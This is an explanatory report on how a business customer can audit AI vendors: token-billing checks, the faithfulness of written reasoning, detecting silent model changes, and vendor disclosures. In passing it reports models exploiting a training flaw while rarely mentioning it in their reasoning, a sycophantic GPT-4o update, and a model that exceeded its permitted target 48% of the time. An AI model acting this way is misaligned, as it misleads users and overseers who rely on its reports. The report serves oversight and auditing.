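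CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated responses on average when the vendor had added three fake tokens for every real one, but only 40.1% when the vendor had forged 10% of the tokens. Sun and colleagues argue that a vendor has less reason to cheat by small amounts, which is true of a single response, but 10% of a $1 million annual reasoning bill is $100,000. A customer could improve its chances of detecting inflation by checking more responses, but this would also raise more false alarms. The network that compares reasoning with answers wrongly flagged about 12% of honest samples. The full procedure reduces the harm by testing further samples before any accusation, but a vendor that still fails must disclose the original reasoning to clear itself.

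*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) presents PALACE, a method that predicts from only the prompt and the answer how much reasoning an exchange should have needed. A reported token count far above the prediction is suspicious. But a model can use very different amounts of reasoning on the same question, so the method has to tolerate a wide range.

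Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, address the splitting of words into extra tokens. Their auditor knows how likely the model is to choose each possible next token, and can therefore estimate how many tokens the model would normally use for a given text. For each response *i*, the auditor subtracts this estimate from the reported count to get the excess *E*ᵢ, and updates a running score that starts at 1:

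*M*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λ*E*ᵢ)

The number λ sets how strongly each response affects the score. The auditor raises the alarm if the score exceeds 20. With an honest vendor, the excesses average zero and the expected score stays at 1, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. In the experiments, the test detected misreporting within about 70 responses. However, the auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which an outsider can get for an open-weight model but normally not for a proprietary one. The test also requires the text itself, so it does not cover hidden reasoning.

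Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Inflation* that a dishonest vendor can pass all three of these checks because the vendor supplies or controls the evidence they use, so a pass is weak evidence that a bill is right.

Spot checks with cryptographic proofs would be harder to fool. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which an auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and only afterwards asks the vendor to prove that it ran the promised model and counted the tokens correctly. If the vendor cheats on 10% of requests and the check detects only 1% of the bad responses it examines, each request has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the vendor, and about 3,000 requests give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. That many checks would add very little work for a service that handles billions of requests, and in tests the scheme slowed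 the system by about 1% or less. However, the scheme assumes that the vendor cheats on at least a tenth of requests, and it works only if the vendor takes part.

*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that needs no cooperation from the vendor but covers only visible text. The auditor sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with an addition that encourages a longer answer. The addition makes an honest service's answer much longer, but it has much less effect if the vendor has already secretly lengthened its answers. On four open-weight models, the audit detected 85.1% of manipulation on average, with false alarms below 2%.

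The researchers then tried it on 15 commercial services and flagged seven. Their definition of manipulation covers any undisclosed change that lengthens the billed output, even one meant to improve the answers, so a flag gives a customer grounds to ask the vendor what it adds to its prompts but does not prove fraud. For hidden reasoning, a customer acting alone can set a token limit, track the reported token counts and compare the cost of a finished task between vendors, but can't confirm the billed count.

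### What the raw text would be worth

Even if the insurer obtained the raw reasoning, the officer would want to know whether the reasons in it produced the refusal. A model can write a plausible justification for an answer that something else determined.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the model's reasoning would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. R1 is an open-weight model, so a company could have read all of its written reasoning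 and still missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a deliberate flaw that rewarded certain wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Long explanations were no more trustworthy, since reasoning that left out a hint was, on average, longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

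These results can't reliably tell us how often a claims agent's written reasoning would mislead. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The hints were also artificial, and a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. A long calculation is harder to do without written steps, so written reasoning may be a better guide to how a model worked out a payment than to why it favoured one reading of a clause. Still, the experiments are enough to show that a company can't assume the written reasoning is a complete and accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

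Genuine reasoning also contains dead ends. Sun and colleagues took samples that their relevance check had misjudged and asked a language model to assess the original text. It also judged 36.7% of the real reasoning passages among them to be unrelated to the answer. An auditor who finds one alarming sentence may be reading an idea that the audited model considered and dropped.

Summarizing the reasoning is another step at which information can be lost. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but customers have no original to compare them with. The summaries may also reveal little about what caused an answer. OpenAI's sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" is nearly 80 words long, mostly about keeping the answer brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm.

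Reasoning is therefore most useful as a source of leads. If the summary for the refused claim mentioned a storm exclusion, the officer could open the current policy and see within minutes that it has no such exclusion. If the summary didn't mention the policyholder's postcode, the postcode could still have affected the decision. The insurer should turn summaries on for the claims agent and store them with the trace, but an investigator should not close a case based on a summary alone.

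The officer can test a suspected cause without reading any reasoning, using the method of the hint experiment. Suppose the officer runs the claim 20 times with the old policy and 20 times with the current one, changing nothing else. If the agent refuses 19 times with the old policy and once with the current one, the old policy almost certainly caused the refusal. The same test works for a postcode, a surname or a sentence in the instructions. The result applies to the original decision only if the model and the software around it have not changed since.

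## How can a company tell that the model or product has changed?

A company can first check the model's name. Developers release models as snapshots, fixed versions whose trained parameters (weights) stay the same for as long as customers can use them. Some names refer to one snapshot, while others are aliases that point to the newest, so the model behind an alias can change while the customer's code stays the same. If the insurer's claims agent calls its model by an alias, a test from March may have used a different model from the one behind a refusal in June.

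### Names that move and names that expire

A model's name doesn't always show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, as it stood in late 2026, `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot but `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias. The naming rule changed with the 4.6 generation; before that, fixed names included a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. An older Anthropic page, *The next generation of Claude Models*, advised customers to use dated names in production because the company usually moved an alias within a week of a new release. An engineer who applies the new rule to an older name could mistake an alias for a fixed snapshot and miss a change of model.

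OpenAI also has dated snapshots and undated aliases. It set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for some of its GPT-5 snapshots. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether the alias `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after its snapshot was shut down, and which model it would then point to. Customers who use an alias need to check which model it points to when an old snapshot is retired as well as when a new one is released.

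Fixed snapshots also expire. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations* page as it stood at the start of December 2026. It gave exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing on 23 November that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027. Requests for the model fail after that date. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells cloud platform customers to look up the dates themselves. Amazon sets its own retirement schedule for models on Bedrock, as Google does for the version of Claude it manages.

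OpenAI notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation. *Deprecation notice* reproduces an email announcing that a group of older models would shut down over the following three to six months. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the notice period for `chatgpt-4o-latest`, a moving alias, as 18 November 2025 to 17 February 2026. The insurer has the notice period to test a replacement on its own claims, and that may be short if the agent's instructions need rewriting for the new model.

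A redirected request is harder to notice than a failed one. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to another model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers' software kept working, and although Together AI listed the redirect in its public changelog, Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes the switch as silent.

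Two customers can also get different systems under the same name at the same time. Vendors test changes on some users first, adapt products to particular countries, and route requests between groups of servers. Hosts of open-weight models may store the weights at different levels of numerical precision to save money (quantisation). In tests that researchers ran in 2026, DeepInfra served DeepSeek V3.2 in a 4-bit format and Atlas Cloud served it in an 8-bit one.

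### What a fixed snapshot leaves open

A snapshot fixes the weights, but other parts of the service also affect the answers. Anthropic says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (which picks each token from the model's probabilities) can change while the model's name stays the same. It tells customers that such a change is the most likely cause if a stable model starts behaving differently. In a workspace product, the vendor also controls the harness, including the hidden instructions and the default amount of reasoning.

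Responses from OpenAI's older Completions API include a more exact identifier, `system_fingerprint`, which is a code for the configuration that handled the request. Developers were supposed to treat a new code as a sign of change. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether customers could rely on it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt from the same account, with the same settings, to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 codes. One dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 returned 163 different codes. Even the most stable name, a GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, returned 37, and its most common code appeared in only 18.8% of responses.

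This doesn't mean that OpenAI changed GPT-4.1 163 times. Machines with different codes might give the same answers, and OpenAI has not published exactly what the code stands for. But the code changes too often for a customer to use it to decide when to retest. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer Responses API.

### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, some customers got worse answers from Claude although the models' names had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the worse answers to three overlapping infrastructure bugs.

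The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's router started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the misrouting far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that if a user's first message went to the wrong server, later ones probably would too. Some customers could therefore have repeated problems while others noticed none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

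The second bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug came from new code for choosing the next token. At the time, the servers used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens quickly, but it sometimes returned completely wrong ones, depending on details such as how many requests the chips were handling together. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

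How much the bugs affected a customer depended on which platform it used. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud, and the other two bugs did not affect those platforms. In an older version of its model list, Anthropic had told customers that snapshots with the same date were identical across all platforms and did not change. This may have been true of the weights, but customers on different platforms did not get equally good answers.

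Anthropic's tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its overall test scores hardly changed. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but at first nobody connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic said it had since developed more sensitive tests and would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use.

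If the claims agent had refused the storm-damage claim on 31 August 2025, its trace would have shown the right snapshot, a normal response time and no error. The officer could have learned of the misrouting only from Anthropic's report, which came out more than two weeks later and does not identify individual requests.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Anthropic changed the harness, but the weights and the API were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse and also affected Cowork and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents.

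| Start (2026) | What Anthropic changed | What users noticed | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits | Less intelligent answers | 7 April |
| 26 March | Deleted old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour; because of a bug, the deletion then repeated on every turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | 10 April |
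| 16 April | Told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more | Worse code | 20 April |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately and explained it in a message in the product. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits, and it thought the trade worthwhile until users objected.

The second was a mistake that got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week after the investigation began.

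The third change passed several weeks of internal testing with no drop in the evaluations Anthropic ran. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. A customer with a few dozen test cases would be unlikely to detect a drop of that size.

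The changes began on different dates and affected different groups of users, so together they looked like a vague, uneven decline. Anthropic received complaints from early March but couldn't at first tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions and to introduce risky changes gradually.

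None of these problems affected companies that called the same models through the API with their own harness. The insurer's claims agent would have been safe, but its staff's assistant might have been affected. Customers had some clues, since the second bug probably also made users reach their usage limits faster. The insurer could record the version number of each tool its staff use, set the reasoning effort itself where the product allows it, and investigate sudden shifts in token use.

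### One name for several models

ChatGPT users had a similar experience a year earlier, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. The name stayed the same throughout, so a company that had approved the assistant on 20 April could not tell from the name that it was using a different model a week later.

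Authorities have run into the same problem. In late December 2025, reports said that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission and a group of US state attorneys general took action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

### Comparing samples of answers

Users noticed most of these problems before the vendor explained them, but complaints are slow and vague. A company can also run a statistical test for change, which compares many answers at once. Comparing two answers to the same question isn't enough, because a model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most probable token,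 answers can vary because the calculation shifts slightly with the other requests a server is handling.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that needs only the text of the answers. The tester collects one sample now and has another from an earlier date, or from a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which both have the same token. The tester then calculates a distance *D*:

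*D* = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

If one unchanged model wrote both samples, answers are as similar between the samples as within them, and *D* is close to zero. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the tester can pool the two samples, split them at random many times and recalculate *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the samples differ.

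With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a range of alterations, such as quantisation, with a median success rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 of them gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Some services' answers differed from the original model's more than a completely different model's would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

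The insurer could use this test on a proprietary model by comparing this month's answers with last month's, using prompts from its own claims work. Running it hourly would be expensive, though. Later research put the cost at $146 a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices.

### Is it the model the vendor named?

A company can detect that a service has changed by comparing samples of its output from two dates. To check whether a host runs the model it advertises, the company needs output from a trusted source for comparison. For an open-weight model, it can get that output by running the published weights.

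Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt once to the service and 100 times to their own copy of the model. They score every answer by how highly the local model ranks its tokens, sort the answers by score, and note where the service's answer falls. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so its positions over 100 prompts should be spread evenly. If they bunch together, something differs between the service and the local copy. The prompts can be ordinary questions, which makes it hard for a dishonest host to recognise the test and send only those prompts to the genuine model.

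The test could often detect when a 4-bit version of a model had been substituted, but it missed most 8-bit substitutions. It also requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's proprietary models.

Small differences in formatting can distort the results of such tests. When Zhu and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' method to a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, they detected a difference every time. The host was leaving out a space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, they detected a difference only 21% of the time. A company that gets an alarm should therefore check the answers for formatting differences before accusing the provider of changing the model.

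The risk of substitution is greatest with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models (2026)* found that at one such "shadow API", the answers sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official models' answers on two benchmarks. The paper also warns that passing such a test does not certify a reseller, because the test covers only the samples examined.

A reseller could also swap in a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL (2026)*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that detects this by looking for a few answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model. Honest hosts also alter their answers, for instance with their own default instructions or temperature, but such settings shift all the answers a little rather than adding a few very unusual ones.

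No method that relies on outputs alone can establish whether a model has changed if the vendor is determined to hide it. Ristea and Mavroudis cite an earlier comparison by Cai and colleagues, which found software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitutions. Cryptographic proof of which model ran would be stronger evidence, but it needs the vendor's cooperation.

### Tracking the model's probabilities

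Some APIs return the answer along with log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These contain much more information than the chosen token. If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 90% to 80%, a customer who sees the probabilities can notice with very few requests, instead of the many needed when only the answers are visible.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent services the single letter "x" every hour and asked for one token in return. The log-probabilities varied slightly from request to request, so the researchers averaged each token's value over 24 requests and compared it with the average over the next 24. With *n* tokens, and averages *a* before and *b* after, the score is

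*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|) / *n*

In tests on open-weight models, this approach could detect a change as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

The researchers then followed 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. They counted a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, where customers might have expected more stability. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

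The method found no changes on 19 OpenAI services, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which was steady from June to December 2025. The same snapshot returned 129 different fingerprint codes in the spring of 2026. The periods don't overlap, but the results suggest that the codes changed far more often than the model's behaviour.

Most customers can't use this method, because only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned log-probabilities. A provider can also make the checks more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

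### Prompts with two tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that achieves similar sensitivity using only the model's answers. The method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), uses prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely output.

A model gives every possible next token a score, and the temperature *T* determines how strongly a difference in scores affects the choice. For two tokens with scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, the ratio of their probabilities is

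*p*₁ / *p*₂ = *e*^((*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*)

If the scores are equal, the ratio is 1 and the model picks each token half the time, whatever the temperature. If a tiny change to the model then raises the first score by 0.01, the ratio at a temperature of 1 becomes 1.01, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the model almost never picks the second token. On a prompt where the first token already scored much higher, the same change makes no visible difference, because the model was already choosing that token every time.

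Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, a small change to the model becomes undetectable on a prompt with a single top token, but almost any change produces a signal that grows without limit if the top tokens are tied. Exact ties should be extremely rare, but near-ties behave like ties because computers round the scores and small variations in the calculation can tip the choice either way.

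The method has two stages:

1. Finding the prompts. The tester sends many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. Any prompt that produces more than one first token is a tied prompt, or "border input". The tester keeps a few of these and samples each one 50 times to record how often each token appears. On most services, finding a tied prompt took fewer than 1,500 requests.
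2. Checking for change. At regular intervals, the tester sends each tied prompt again, a few times, and compares the first tokens with the record. If a prompt that used to produce two tokens now produces only one, or produces a new one, the model may have changed.

The researchers first tried this on nine open-weight models that they had altered by known amounts, using five tied prompts and three requests per prompt at each check. They measured accuracy by ROC AUC, the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. B3IT reached 0.9, at a cost of about $2.2 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The next-best method that uses only the answers, a version of the test by Gao and colleagues, reached 0.61 at that price and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

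They then monitored 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found changes on eight of them. One was Together AI's redirect of its Mistral model, which the company's changelog confirmed. Two others involved the same DeepSeek model at different hosts and may have been similar swaps. The other five have no confirmed explanation. These results show how often a service's behaviour shifted noticeably, but not how often a host was hiding something.

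### How often would the alarm be false?

Suppose the insurer has five tied prompts and sends each one three times per check. On an unchanged model, each tied token appears with probability 1/2. The chance that all three answers to one prompt are the same is

2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

A quarter of the time, then, an unchanged prompt looks as if it has lost its tie. If the insurer raised an alarm whenever any of the five prompts did this, it would get a false alarm in 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76%, of its checks. If it waited until all five did it at once, and the prompts were independent, the chance would be

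(1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024

or about one false alarm in a thousand checks. Hourly checks would still produce eight or nine a year. Requiring two such results in a row would reduce the chance to about one in a million.

However, if the model changes but one of the five prompts keeps its tie, the insurer will usually miss the change under the strict rule, because that prompt will still show both tokens. Chauvin and colleagues therefore measured how far the observed token shares were from the recorded shares, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged over the prompts. With three requests per prompt, an unchanged model averages about 0.25, and a model that has lost all its ties scores about 0.5. In the live study, they counted a change only if the average stayed above 0.5 for at least four days.

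That rule filters out false alarms, but it also filters out short-lived faults. It would have worked for Together AI's permanent redirect but probably not for a routing error that peaked for an hour. Faults that affect few requests are hard to catch with or without the rule. In early August 2025, when Anthropic's router was misdirecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a check of 15 independent requests would have had only an 11% chance of including a misdirected one.

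### What the tests miss

An alarm shows that the answers have changed, but not whether they are better or worse. Together AI moved its customers to a newer and larger model, which may have done their work better. A change that makes the claims agent refuse fewer valid claims could set off the same alarm as one that makes it refuse more. After an alarm, the insurer should rerun its own test cases, which can measure whether quality fell.

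The alarm also doesn't identify the cause, which could be new weights, new hardware, a changed instruction or a software update. *What the Middleman Delivers (2026)* points out that tracking tied prompts detects a change from the starting point but doesn't establish which model was there to begin with. If a reseller was already cheating when the insurer took its first sample, B3IT would find nothing wrong as long as the cheating stayed the same.

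The method also requires access to the first token the model produces, which in reasoning models is often part of the reasoning. The researchers could sometimes switch reasoning off or read its first word, but the reasoning of two gpt-oss models was hidden on Amazon Bedrock, so they could not run the test there. They found at least one tied prompt on 78% of the 131 services. Because the test checks only the start of an answer, it can miss a change that only makes answers shorter.

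Customers can't run B3IT as designed on Anthropic's newer models because they can't change the temperature setting. According to Anthropic, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects the setting altogether, and earlier versions reject any value but the default on Claude 4.7 and later models. If the insurer's agent uses Claude Opus 5.5, the older comparison by Gao and colleagues is the better choice because it works on ordinary random answers.

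These tests examine the API, so none of them would have caught the 2026 changes to Claude Code, where the fault was in the product. To monitor a workspace assistant, the insurer would have to give the assistant the same tasks at regular intervals, with the same files and settings, and compare the results.

All the comparisons over time depend on a sample from before the change, which can't be collected afterwards. The insurer should therefore save the claims agent's answers to a fixed set of prompts on the day it approves the agent. Ten answers to each of 25 prompts would make only 250 answers. After the wrongly refused claim, the officer could repeat the prompts and test for a difference. If there were none, a lasting change of model would be less likely, but a temporary fault like the one on 31 August 2025 could have started and ended before the test. To rule that out, the officer would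 need a sample taken close to the day of the refusal.

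## What do vendors disclose about accuracy and failures?

A statistical test can show that the model behind the claims agent has changed, but not how often the agent refuses valid claims. The insurer can first look for that figure in what the vendors publish. Before signing a contract, it can read launch announcements, benchmark scores and the developer's system card, which describes the model's tests, abilities and risks. Once it is a customer, it also gets change notices and a status page.

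### Launch pages and status pages

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. The model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer work much closer to what an office assistant does. A buyer who noticed only the first two scores would expect too much, and none of the three tests measures how often the model misreads an exclusion clause.

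OpenAI tested whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-6 Astra never did, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. But the 48% is for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards, so customers who had the safeguards on may have seen a much lower rate.

Some claims come without numbers. A heading in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reads "Professional outputs that match industry standards". To rely on that claim, the insurer would need to know which documents OpenAI compared with which standards, and who judged them.

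Status pages mostly report outages, slow responses and failed requests, because the vendor's software can count those automatically. A wrong answer that arrives on time looks like a success, as it did when Anthropic misrouted some Claude requests in August 2025.

### One system card and the insurer's six questions

Suppose the claims agent runs on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has sections on harmful requests, attacks, health, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), alignment and dangerous capabilities. The table compares the card with the questions the risk officer has to answer about the refused claim.

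| Officer's question | What the card covers | What the officer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Use: what did the agent receive and answer? | Nothing about individual customers | The insurer's own trace |
| Reasoning: why did it choose refusal? | Tests of how well an observer can detect misbehaviour by the model | The reasoning behind this refusal |
| Changes: had anything changed since the last test? | The model as OpenAI tested it before September | Later changes to the service and to the insurer's instructions |
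| Failure rates: how often does it refuse valid claims? | Hallucinations in cases that users flagged, and performance on health questions | A rate for claims like the insurer's |
| Data: who received the policyholder's details? | The data OpenAI used to build the model | The contract, the data settings and the list of subprocessors |
| The vendor's own tests: did OpenAI test for this error? | Most of the card, including tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | A test on insurance decisions |

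The card is most useful for the last question, though its tests mainly concern other dangers. It spends about one page on hallucinations and about 27 on monitorability, which is how easily an observer can detect misbehaviour. This makes sense for a developer worried about cyberattacks or a model that deceives its operators, but the insurer's most likely problem is an ordinary mistake about a document.

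Two of the tests are closer to the insurer's situation. One, in the part on deceiving users, gives the model a broken search tool. The claims agent searches a policy database, so the insurer would want to know whether the model reports a failed search or makes up a result. The other test measures hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. These cases are useful for comparing two models on known weak points, but they are not a random sample of ordinary work. A model that gets 10% of them wrong could have a far lower error rate on routine claims, or a higher one if claims are harder than what users usually ask.

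Cards also change after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later, it corrected several figures that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". It also corrected the effort level at which Fable had done best on one benchmark. These errors are small, but a buyer comparing products could have credited a result to the wrong one. The insurer should save a dated copy of the card it relied on.

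Model names matter because one system card can cover systems that behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* for the 5.1 versions (1 September 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as two configurations of a single model. Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A test on Mythos may therefore poorly predict how often Fable refuses legitimate requests.

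### How much do developers publish?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. Developers get a point for each specified piece of information they publish about their main model. The indicators cover the data, computing and other resources behind the model (34 indicators), the model and its release (30), and what happens after release (36).

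Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers collected public information with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The companies' final scores averaged about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Microsoft declined to take part, so the index has no score for it.

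One company that declined argued that this type of transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell mainly to businesses. The results don't support that view, since IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs are all such firms. Wan and colleagues suggest that business buyers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it.

For a customer, the individual indicators are more informative than the totals:

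| Information about the main model | Developers that publish it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A change log | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| How well the safeguards added in training work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |

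The last row affects how far a buyer can trust a benchmark score. If a model saw the test questions during training, it may have memorised the answers, and its score would then overstate how well it handles new material, such as the insurer's claims. No developer published enough for a buyer to rule this out.

Developers also published little about what happened after release. On average they earned 25% of the points for data on usage and 43% of those for monitoring, which includes reporting misuse and summarising users' feedback. Some developers, including IBM and Writer, said they lack data on how much their business customers use the models and for what. A developer without that data couldn't calculate a failure rate for the insurer's claims.

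None of the 100 indicators covers how often a model gives wrong answers in customers' daily work. A developer could score 100 without publishing that figure, so IBM's score of 95 is evidence that it is open but doesn't show that its models are accurate.

The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the two years aren't directly comparable because only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, presents the December 2025 edition as the current one. That edition covers models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so it is now a better guide to the companies' disclosure practices than to the models they sell. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible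 AI, which includes fairness and privacy.

### What do the makers of agents publish?

Tests of a whole agent would be more useful to the insurer than tests of the model alone, but few vendors publish them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, including 13 for business workflows. It recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from public documents and correspondence with the makers, but did not test the agents.

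The 2025 AI Agent Index found no results from the maker's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents it covered, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had system cards specific to the agent. Business agents were missing the most safety information, at 66%, compared with 44% for agents that work through a chat window.

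Information about monitoring was also uneven. Ten agents showed detailed records of their actions and reasoning, while six gave only summarised reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many business agents, public documents did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs. The insurer should find this out before it buys.

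HubSpot offers Breeze agents, which businesses set up by filling in templates. It lists security and privacy certifications and names a firm that tested its defences against break-ins, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for that test. The certifications concern how HubSpot protects data, so it could keep them even if its agents gave wrong answers. A test by either HubSpot or the customer alone would miss part of the system because, as Staufer and colleagues point out, HubSpot can't foresee every use of its agents and the customer can't inspect the underlying model.

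These counts cover only what the researchers could find. A vendor may show test results to customers under a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

### A sepsis warning that missed most cases

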